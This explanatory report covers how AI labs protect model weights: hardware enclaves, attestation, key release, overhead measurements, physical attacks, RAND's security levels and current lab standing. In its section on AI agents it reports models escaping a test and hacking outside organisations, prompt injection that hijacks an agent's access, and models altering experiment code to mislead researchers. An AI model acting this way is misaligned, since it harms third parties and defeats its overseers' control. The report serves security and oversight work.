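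**Boot and measurement.** As the server starts up, a security chip computes a hash of each stage and combines the hashes into a final value, which changes if anyone has altered the startup software, the loader or the relevant settings. This value cannot show that the original loader was harmless, because someone who had broken into the machine on which engineers build the loader could have added malicious code before it was measured. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, which let several parties compile the same source code and compare the results.

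**Attestation.** The hardware signs a document containing these measurements and a public key that the enclave has just generated. Another computer can check the signature and learn which software is running without trusting an administrator. This works only while the signing key stays secret, since anyone who had it could sign a false document.

**Key release.** The developer stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. The loader sends its attestation document to the key server, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If they match, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the loader's public key, so only this loader can decrypt it. An intruder who copies the encrypted weights or intercepts the encrypted key cannot decrypt either.

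Security depends heavily on where the key server runs. A cloud company's standard key service is convenient, but someone who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the service's rules and then request the key. The developer can instead run the key server on its own machine, but then has to build it well and connect it over an outside network. It can also put the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively call for this last option.

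Whoever manages the approved list also has to remove old loaders from it. Otherwise an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, pass the check because that version is still on the list, receive the key and exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, the developer could keep the key server disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights.

**Decryption inside the enclave.** The loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator. With NVIDIA's confidential mode, the cloud company's administrators and hypervisor cannot read the weights in transit. But Anthropic also wanted to use accelerators that did not fully support confidential computing. Its loader runs in a separate virtual machine that the hypervisor isolates from the others, and Anthropic says that for now it relies on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The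 loader also accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which requires review by several engineers.

This version protects the weights against a flaw in Anthropic's serving software and against an employee who controls that software, but not against the cloud company. It is still useful because the serving software handles requests from the public, and an outsider is more likely to find a way into it than into the hypervisor.

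**Encrypted prompts and answers.** A customer's request is encrypted before it reaches Anthropic. The API server decrypts it, converts the text to tokens, and encrypts the tokens so that only the loader can decrypt them. The answer returns the same way. In a stricter arrangement, the customer's software checks the attestation and encrypts the request directly for the enclave, so the API server can't decrypt it. Encrypting prompts and answers protects customers' data but doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

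| Step | Who loses the ability to read or interfere | Whom the developer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Boot and measurement | Anyone who swaps the software on the server | The people who reviewed and built the loader |
| Attestation | Administrators who misreport what is running | The hardware maker and the holder of the signing key |
| Key release | Anyone who copies the encrypted weights | The key server and everyone who can change its rules |
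| Decryption in the enclave | The rest of the serving software and its operators | The loader, the hardware and, in Anthropic's version, the cloud company |
| Encrypted prompts and answers | Anyone who reads the traffic | The loader and the API server |

A thief could still take the encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as a risk. It is less serious for weights than for diplomatic cables, because if the thief can only decrypt the model years later, anyone will probably be able to download a better one by then.

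### How much slower the model runs

Published slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third, even on similar hardware. In the table, the serving figures show the loss in throughput (text produced per second), and the training figures show the extra time per step.

| Hardware | Model and task | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
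| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | About 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), serving | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, serving | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Several models, serving | 13 to 27% | Yin and Wang |
| Eight B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, training with 16-bit numbers | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
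| Eight B200s | Same model, training with 8-bit numbers | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that the performance loss on the older Hopper chips was below 7 percent for most typical requests and almost zero for larger models.

The studies agree that confidential mode barely slows the GPU itself. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its usual speed in this mode. The slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. Data moved between them at 11 gigabytes per second instead of 55, and each transfer or command also adds a fixed delay.

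Asad and Grunseid measured how these small delays add up. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each command sent to a B200. Their serving software sent about 185 commands for every step in which the model, Qwen3.5-9B, generated new tokens, which adds up to about 2.2 milliseconds per step. Each step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 6.8 with it, so the server produced a third less text in the same time. The GPU can accept many commands bundled as one, and in a synthetic test, bundling cut the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the ordinary time.

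The other main remedy is to use a separate thread to copy each new token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts its next step during this copying, but in confidential mode the software has to wait. The separate thread removes most of that wait. Yin and Wang report that it recovered up to 92 percent of the lost throughput on the B300 when many people used the model at once, though they returned the machine before they could repeat the result. Simply turning off one scheduling option recovered 57 percent.

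The slowdown therefore depends on the software at least as much as on the chip. A laboratory with engineers who tune its serving software could probably keep it to a few percent, while a company that runs a standard package may lose a third of its speed. The slowdown also depends on the type of work. On eight B200s with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14 percent when its answers were 256 tokens long and about 1 percent when they were 2,048 tokens long, because reading the prompt requires much more encrypted traffic between GPUs than writing each token does.

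These measurements come from single servers, and most of Yin and Wang's are single runs. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, which benefit if the slowdown is small. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable gap in throughput, but the larger of the two models tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. An operator may therefore need more spare machines than the average slowdown suggests.

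### Why training is harder to protect

GPUs that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. In one common arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs then add up the adjustments each has calculated, so every copy changes the same way.

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much encryption this requires. The GPUs pass their adjustments around a ring. With n GPUs, it takes n − 1 rounds to add the adjustments and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. Each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives in every round, so it performs 4 × (n − 1) operations, or 4 × k × (n − 1) if the software splits the adjustments into k batches. With four GPUs, each training step takes 60 operations per GPU for ResNet-50, a small image model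 with 5 batches, and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 142.

In their tests with four GPUs, protection made a training step take 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Using fewer, larger batches reduced the GPT-2 XL figure to about 3 times. NVIDIA had not yet released the software needed to train on several GPUs in one enclave, so the team imitated the encryption with its own code on H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid later measured NVIDIA's own link encryption on B200 chips and found the much smaller slowdowns in the table. With 8-bit numbers, the GPUs calculate faster but still exchange the same amount of data, so encryption takes a larger share of each step.

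Even the newer figures cover only one server with eight GPUs. The Olmo team used up to 1,024 chips for pretraining, which would fill 128 such servers. Network cards normally copy data directly between the memory of GPUs in different servers, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead pass through the processor and the encrypted staging area at both ends, roughly the path that Yin and Wang found to be five times slower. Neither team measured training across several servers. A new standard called TDISP would let network cards and GPUs join the enclave directly, but the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

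A large cluster also contains more equipment that the developer has to trust. Jain and colleagues point out that the largest system NVIDIA can protect as a unit is a single rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, and that one machine without confidential computing is enough to break the protection of the whole cluster. Yin and Wang found a gap in the attestation even within a server. The cloud company runs the software that controls the switches between GPUs, and the customer has no signed proof of its version or configuration. This gap affects any model spread over several GPUs, during both training and serving.

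Hardware enclaves also make training harder to debug. NVIDIA disables its GPU tracing tools and restricts precise timers because an outsider could use them to learn what is in protected memory, but engineers need the same tools to find out why a training run is slow. They may also need to inspect the weights or activations when a run goes wrong, and to change the training code many times a week. Each change would need a review, a signature and a new entry on the key server's approved list, whereas a loader for finished models can stay the same for months. Without a review of every change, the approval would become a formality.

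### Announced and deployed systems

It is unclear whether any leading developer pretrains or post-trains its models in enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the design of such a system in their paper, but they mention two options for models that need SL4 or SL5. The developer could train on ordinary servers with strict security, then encrypt the finished weights and destroy the unencrypted copies. Or it could train inside an enclave, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. Anthropic does not announce in either of its 2025 documents that it trains models inside an enclave.

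Companies sell encrypted processing for inference. The model developer Cohere's *Security Model* describes its Model Vault Encrypted service, which aims to hide customers' prompts and answers even from the operator of the servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out confidential virtual machines, and by early 2025 Microsoft had begun to offer them with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, according to Lee and colleagues.

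*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch a service of this kind by mid-2027. It argues that a system built to hide customers' questions from the provider would also protect the weights, since a thief would have to break the same defences. If so, demand for privacy could fund security that a laboratory might not otherwise buy. But in June 2026, Jain and colleagues wrote that most inference still ran without confidential computing, and they blamed added delays of around 10 to 20 percent. The more recent measurements suggest that tuning the software could remove much of that delay.

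### Attackers who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from ordinary parts for under $1,000, placed it between a server's memory and its motherboard, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The memory encryption in the Intel and AMD servers they tested always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, so someone who watches for long enough can recognise repeated values. The researchers used this to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestations.

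With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. A key server would check the signature, find it valid and send the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, because the customer's check of the whole system depends partly on the processor's attestation. Two similar attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory.

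Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products stop physical attacks of this kind. RAND, however, wants enclaves at SL4 and SL5 to protect against physical attacks. A laboratory therefore cannot claim those levels just by buying confidential-computing hardware. It also needs guards, cameras and sealed racks, and has to trust the people who service the machines.

How much physical attacks matter depends on where the machine is. In a guarded data centre, an attacker would have to get in, open a server and leave a device there unnoticed. If the developer sends an encrypted model to a customer's own building, the customer can open the server whenever it likes. If Mistral had supplied the Miqu model this way, the files that a customer's employee posted online would have been unreadable. But a customer determined to steal the model would have had plenty of time to try a physical attack.

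According to Lee and colleagues, NVIDIA's protection is meant to cover someone who taps the cables between chips, but it treats the memory inside the GPU's package as safe. It also doesn't cover side-channel attacks, in which an observer infers information from how long operations take, how much power they use or which parts of memory the program accesses, without reading the protected data itself. NVIDIA's restrictions on timers make some of these attacks harder. Most of the side channels that Jain and colleagues describe reveal details such as a model's size or design, not its weights. A side channel that leaked a decryption key would be far more serious, because a key is only a few dozen bytes long and gives access to everything encrypted with it.

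### When the approved program leaks the weights

Attestation shows which program is running but doesn't show whether that program is safe. The loader holds the decrypted weights and has a connection to the outside. A bug in the code that reads incoming requests, or a harmful change that an engineer slipped past reviewers, could cause the loader to send out the weights while its attestation remained valid.

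The loader should therefore be small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise including as little outside software as possible, because each added library could contain a flaw or a planted backdoor. If a developer had built a malicious version of LiteLLM from the Mercor breach into its loader, the security chip would have measured it with the rest of the loader, and the key server would have approved it.

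Anthropic is considering further safeguards at the loader, which could limit how much data leaves the servers that hold decrypted weights, or refuse to run the model without a signature from a safety classifier. The signature requirement would probably have exposed the eleven-month gap in classifier coverage on Anthropic's contractor platforms within a day, because the model would have stopped answering there as soon as the classifiers were off.

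### CloakLM: shuffling the weights in memory

If GPU memory holds the weights unencrypted, someone who copies its contents may be able to rebuild the model. This is easier because serving software stores each layer in one long block, with the blocks in order. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to remove this order, using about 300 lines of code and no special hardware.

CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters each layer across the GPU's physical memory in 2-megabyte pieces, which it can move again later. The GPU keeps a table of where the pieces are, so the model runs normally, but someone who copies the raw memory does not have the table. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity of the connection between the processor and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows attempts to copy data out through it. In the team's test, copying 48 gigabytes took more than 8 minutes instead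 of about 45 seconds.

The researchers tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 models of 14 and 30 billion parameters. To rebuild a model from a memory copy, they grouped neighbouring pieces and tried different orders until the result gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they recovered 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, they could not recover even 64 megabytes in the same time, an amount made up of 32 pieces that can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

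Loading a model took 9 to 36 seconds longer. After that, performance stayed stable as long as reshuffles were rare, such as one every 1,500 steps of running the model. Each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds, so more frequent reshuffling slowed the model proportionally.

The scheme may be weaker than the number of possible orders suggests, because an attacker does not have to try them at random. Neighbouring parts of a weight matrix may have similar statistics, which an attacker might use to piece the matrix back together. The researchers did not test this kind of attack, and they say that they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. CloakLM also assumes that the operating system, the hypervisor and the drivers are trustworthy, since anyone who controls them can read the table. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust those parts, so the two methods work well together.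 CloakLM makes a copy of GPU memory harder to use, while an enclave prevents a compromised hypervisor from reading the table.

### Computing on weights that nobody decrypts

Cryptographers have long worked on ways to compute without decrypting anything, which would remove the need to trust the hardware. The two main methods are homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers to get an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. Usually the customer encrypts the prompt and the server applies unencrypted weights to it, which protects the prompt but not the model. To protect the model, the developer would have to encrypt the weights too, and decrypt every answer itself before the customer could read it. Operations on encrypted numbers are also far slower than ordinary ones. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic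 judged that the method was not yet mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

Multiparty computation splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to different servers. If a weight is 7, for example, three servers might hold 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7. To multiply the weight by 5, each server multiplies its own share by 5 without learning the weight, and the results (60, −45 and 20) add up to 35. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the servers have to send each other messages, and a language model requires billions of such multiplications for every token. The method also fails if an intruder gets into enough of the servers, or if their operators work together.

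In 2023, Dong, Lu and colleagues reported in *PUMA* that their three-server system took about five minutes to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, or more than eight hours for a 100-token answer. The hobbyist who ran a compressed version of the same model on a Raspberry Pi got a token every ten seconds. Newer systems may well be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster than *PUMA* to match an ordinary server. An enclave slows a server by only a few percent when the software is well tuned. It is the only one of these methods a developer could realistically use now for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and many users, although the developer must trust the chip maker and whoever can open the server.

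## Layered security in practice: RAND's SL3 controls and what laboratories have reached

A laboratory that runs its models in enclaves still has to trust the people who review the loader, manage the keys and service the servers. Much of protecting weights is therefore ordinary security, such as deciding who may do what, on which machines and with whose approval. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for the middle of RAND's five security levels, which covers organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND thinks a company can introduce them step by step in six to twelve months.

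### Where the 262 controls come from

RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that government agencies use to secure their systems. Each control is a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. The dual authorisation control, for example, requires two people to approve certain commands, which a laboratory might define as every command that copies or decrypts a model.

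Building on NIST's familiar catalogue of controls saves effort. Thiergart and colleagues, who also based their SL5 draft on it, point out that organisations already using the catalogue can see at once what is new. Introducing 262 controls in a year means about five a week, or ten a week if it is done in six months. That would be very hard for a company with no security programme, but a large laboratory probably has many of the controls already.

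The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. This is close to the 30 that remain on RAND's 2024 list of 38 after excluding the eight that probably only states could use.

### What a thief with a stolen password would meet

If a criminal group seeking a model's weights tricked an engineer into revealing a password, the main kinds of control in NIST's catalogue would obstruct the group at different points.

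Under least privilege, an account can do only what its owner's job requires. For example, the password of an engineer who works on the company's website does not give access to the weights. In a separate list of controls for model weights, RAND recommends encrypting the weights and tying access to a person's role. Permissions tend to accumulate as people change teams, so someone has to remove the old ones.

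A software allowlist names the programs that may run on a machine and blocks everything else. The group can't install its own tools on the engineer's laptop, though it may still be able to do a lot with ordinary programs already on the list. NIST suggests checking each program's hash or signature, since otherwise an intruder could give a malicious program an approved name.

If the stolen account does have access to the weights, the group still needs a second person's approval. NIST advises rotating the approval duty to make it harder for two employees to conspire, and warns that waiting for approval can be dangerous in an emergency. The control also depends on the second person reading each request, and someone who approves fifty routine requests a day may stop doing so.

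The machines that hold the weights can also be on an isolated network that other machines can reach only through a few guarded gateways. The group would have to break into the office network first and then get through a gateway. NIST allows the separation to be physical or logical. Logical separation is cheaper because the networks share equipment, but an intruder who takes over that equipment may be able to remove the separation.

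Monitoring catches some of what the other controls miss. NIST's control on exfiltration suggests watching for unusual volumes of traffic, programs that keep contacting an outside machine, and data hidden inside other files. It also requires organisations to test their defences by trying to get data out.

An employee who wants to steal the weights already has a password and may have a friend who will approve the request. To counter such threats, NIST calls for an insider-threat programme with a team from several departments that can combine technical and personal information. NIST says there is compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues. Personnel records can therefore help, but using them this way raises serious privacy concerns, and NIST advises involving lawyers.

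If the two security layers that RAND requires at SL3 each stop nine attempts in ten, and they fail independently, only one attempt in a hundred gets past both. The layers are not independent if one administrator's account can switch off both, because an intruder who gets that account can disable them together.

### Which parts of the pipeline the controls cover

RAND wrote the standard for weights. Controls of this kind would do much less for some of the other assets in a training pipeline.

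| Asset | What weight controls can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Protect copies on the laboratory's own network | Copies at vendors such as Mercor |
| Checkpoints and base models | Protect them like any other weights | Copies that nobody has recorded |
| Finished weights | Restrict and monitor access | Copies at customers, as with Miqu, and attacks by states |
| Classifiers | Protect the weight files | Changes to thresholds and exemptions, unless the laboratory includes these settings |
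| Architecture and training methods | Make the laboratory's computers harder to enter | Small documents, conversations and memory |
| The model's answers | Almost nothing | Distillation by paying customers |

Other publications fill some of the gaps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' separate levels cover training methods, and *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers backdoors and secret loyalties, meaning hidden behaviour that serves someone other than the owner. It recommends that NIST develop voluntary standards with three levels of protection against tampering, modelled on RAND's scale for theft.

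### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic had introduced many similar measures before RAND published its list. It activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on its own scale, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic says the security measures include limits on outgoing bandwidth, formal procedures for changing important systems, control over the software on employees' devices, and two-party authorisation.

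C# Corner's *AI Safety Level 3 Protections Activated for Claude Opus 4* puts Anthropic's total at over 100 controls. This is less than half the number RAND now recommends, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because one organisation may count as a single control what another divides into five.

ASL-3 and SL3 are better compared by the attackers they cover. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 security at attackers who don't work for a state, while RAND's SL3 has to stop both these outsiders and insiders. A laboratory could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3, despite the shared number. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its safeguards, along with states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic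 reportedly said that neither its own security nor that of any other leading developer was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

*AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that two months later, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. Researchers discuss their work there, so an intruder might learn about training methods without setting off any alarm on the weights, which would normally be stored elsewhere.

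### How much time a bandwidth limit buys

Anthropic gave most attention to its limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that model weights are so large that a slow connection gives defenders more time to notice and block a transfer. The company wrote that it expected the limits to become low enough "over time", so evidently they were not yet low enough in May 2025. Setting them had an immediate benefit, because Anthropic had to find out what data its systems were sending out and why.

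One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 TB | The same model at half the size | Half the size, through ten exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |
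| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 4.6 days |

The third column shows the effect of compression. A thief can quantise the weights from one byte each to half a byte before sending them, and the Miqu leak showed that a quantised model is still useful.

The last column shows the effect of splitting the file. If the limit applies to each machine or connection, a thief who controls ten of them can send a tenth of the file through each. At 10 megabits per second, the theft then takes less than a day instead of nine. A limit on the total leaving the building prevents this, provided the security team has not overlooked an exit. Splitting can also help a thief hide, because ten small transfers to ten destinations look more like ordinary business than one large one.

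A company that sells access to its model must set its total limit on outbound data high enough to deliver the model's answers. If a data centre produces a million tokens per second at about 4 bytes each, its legitimate traffic is 32 megabits per second. An intruder who could use that whole allowance could send a terabyte in less than three days. A cluster that only trains models sends out much less data and can have a far lower limit.

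The limit also works only if someone notices the transfer and stops it in time. If the security team takes a week to investigate an alert, a 4.6-day transfer will finish first. The limit also does not protect small files, such as the documents Linwei Ding took from Google.

### What the SL5 draft adds

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is working out what it would take to stop the most capable states. Its March 2026 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers weights, research software that could help an adversary build a similar model, the inputs through which someone could poison a model, and the outputs that someone could use for distillation.

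The draft confines all work on the most sensitive models to a network with no outside connection. This network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where software may use the weights directly. Each weight enclave is a group of machines in one building, so it is larger than a hardware enclave, which is inside a single server. Only tested and signed code may run there, and engineers may not write and run code interactively.

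Hardware limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The draft assumes the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and calls for other controls if it isn't. A laboratory could reduce the output by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, or by combining many results into a summary. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on an encrypted disk.

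This would make it very difficult to train one model in several places, because clusters normally exchange their adjustments to the weights continuously. Under the draft, people would have to carry those adjustments between buildings on disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day, but they list the problem as an open question.

The buildings would follow American standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have no windows except where safety rules require them, no wireless devices, and double doors that let staff through only after a check. Shielded racks would cut electromagnetic signals from the machines by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Two authorised people would have to be present in these rooms at all times.

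The company would sort staff into five levels according to their access. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's form for security clearances, and the company would recheck them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. According to the draft, private vetting may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service. A company has no right to search government intelligence files, so it may need official help.

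The draft covers only measures that a laboratory has to start years in advance. Constructing a secure building or setting up a vetting programme takes a long time. Chips take even longer to influence, because their maker must include the security features before it sends the design to the factory. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's ordinary processor to isolate their memory, and a laboratory cannot change that after buying them. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

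More money and time may not solve some of the problems. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to be screened for poisoned content and hidden instructions, but admit that the best existing detectors are not good enough against skilled attackers. They also do not know whether any long-distance connection can be safe from a determined state, even if it runs through two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to work on hardware, software, staff and buildings together.

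### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the security assessments. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report, according to Daily Sabah.

Other accounts of the same article differ slightly. Mehta's (2026) summary in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* puts both companies below level 3. According to Faisal, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The difference matters mainly for protection against criminals and insiders, since even full SL3 would not stop a determined state.

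ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports the companies' replies to the Financial Times. Anthropic said that protection against advanced state attackers needed more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither reply, as reported, includes a different rating.

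Faisal adds that Anthropic disputed the article's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems when it made them. Only this small outlet seems to have reported the objection. If the objection is accurate, the ratings deserve some caution, because an assessor without that access can read policies and interview people but can't check whether the second approver reads the requests or whether an alarm goes off during a test.

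The ratings do fit other estimates. Writing in *Security* in May, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few had begun on parts of SL4, and that some were at a much lower level. She also said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, which even SL2 forbids. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the leading companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. These opinions are not fully independent, because people who work on AI security know each other and may have heard the same things. But they are consistent with Anthropic's own reported statement that its security was not good enough for its best models.

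RAND's detailed SL3 standard was about three months old when the article appeared. A laboratory that had started on the day of publication and worked at RAND's fastest pace would have finished in late February 2027. But the laboratories had known the general definition of SL3 since 2024 and had collected a great deal of money since then. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that their spending on security did not match what they said about the risks.

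### AI agents with the access of employees

RAND designed SL3 partly to stop dishonest employees. Laboratories now give AI agents much of the same access, so that they can write code, run experiments and read internal documents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares such systems with human spies like Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who had access to highly secret material. It notes that the American military now runs AI models on classified networks.

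Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which announced the attack days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked three outside organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but a laboratory may not be able to ignore even that low a rate when agents do a large share of its work.

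An agent can cause harm without any aim of its own. An outsider can hide instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. If the agent follows them, the outsider gains whatever access the agent has. A dishonest employee can also use an agent for work that would look suspicious under the employee's own name. Transformer describes a less visible danger, in which a model alters experiment code so that researchers reach wrong conclusions.

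The usual controls need changes before they work on agents. Dual authorisation depends on two people judging a request independently. Two copies of the same model have the same training, so a request that deceives one may well deceive the other. The second approval therefore has to come from a person, or at least from a different model. An insider-threat team also has no personnel file or record of workplace conflict to consult for an agent. But a laboratory can put a model through thousands of tests that no employee would accept before giving it any access.

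An AI agent can act faster than a person can review its actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, one hour of the agent's work takes almost three hours to review. Laboratories therefore have to use software for most of the checking and send only the doubtful actions to people.

Tighter permissions may help more, because they limit the damage even if nobody notices the misbehaviour. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere what the field should work on. Rules for what agents may do ranked third in importance, and the experts thought it would be cost-effective to study how an AI system might attack the machines that run it. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring for agents.

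The SL5 draft lets AI agents write and run experiments only in confined environments with few permissions, outside the weight enclaves. This first version contains no measures specifically against misaligned models, but it predicts that most defences against states will also help against these models. Thiergart does not think any system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people, but she argues that strong containment would gain time to find better solutions.

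### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification, whether by insiders or outsiders. The most natural reading of "unreleased" is "not published for download", which would include the weights of a model that customers use only through an API.

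The law does not set a minimum level of security, or a standard for safety practices around models that a company uses internally. According to Transformer, a developer has to describe how it handles catastrophic risks from internal use and report on them to a state office, normally every three months. The reports are not public. One legal commentator thought that even OpenAI's July incident would not have been reportable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly the same text on internal use.

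The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least outsiders without state support and insiders. For unreleased weights, they agree to keep a register of all copies, encrypt them and restrict access to them, or take equally effective measures. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

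Assets other than weights receive much less attention. The code's measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, and those against insiders also cover models that might copy themselves out. The code has no comparable protections for training methods or data held by vendors. SB 53's security requirement covers only weights. A laboratory could therefore comply with both and still have no plan for a breach like Mercor's.

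If laws required better security, someone would have to check that laboratories complied. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to follow security standards, to learn what might work for AI. The comparison is limited because a nuclear plant changes slowly, while an AI laboratory may replace its main product several times a year.

### Whether security slows research

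The strictest measures would change researchers' daily work. Under the SL5 draft, even a small code change in a weight enclave would need approval first, as it would when training inside hardware enclaves. Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 effort, says that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also considers government clearances too slow and doubts that many leading engineers would move to a remote site in the desert.

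Competition makes it harder for laboratories to accept delays from security. ProtoThema notes that tighter access and stricter handling of research data could slow a company while it is racing others. If security slowed a laboratory by a hypothetical 5 percent, it would lose about 18 days a year relative to competitors that had not taken the same measures.

Those who want more security argue that a rival that steals a finished model may gain months, so losing 18 days to prevent the theft could be reasonable. Whether it is depends on how likely a theft is and how much the measures reduce that likelihood, and nobody has good figures for either. Thiergart adds that a laboratory needs protection even if its competitors have caught up and have no reason to steal. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a laboratory could lose its place after even a short interruption, and rivals would have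 more reason to sabotage each other's work.

A laboratory can also exempt most of its staff from the strictest rules. Under the SL5 draft, engineers and agents can still test new code quickly on the wider network, and only work that needs the weights is done in the enclaves. The task force's plan is to prepare the buildings and chips now and impose the full restrictions only when a model is dangerous enough to justify them. SL3 should be far less disruptive, since RAND intends companies to introduce it gradually within a year.

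None of this removes the disadvantage of being the only company to slow down. Neuberger thinks the laboratories should be required to do more, and a requirement that applied to all of them would at least spread the burden within one country. Thiergart prefers rewards, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, for companies that reach a certain level of security. Either approach would need a reliable way to determine a laboratory's security level, and the dispute over the December ratings suggests that none is in use yet.
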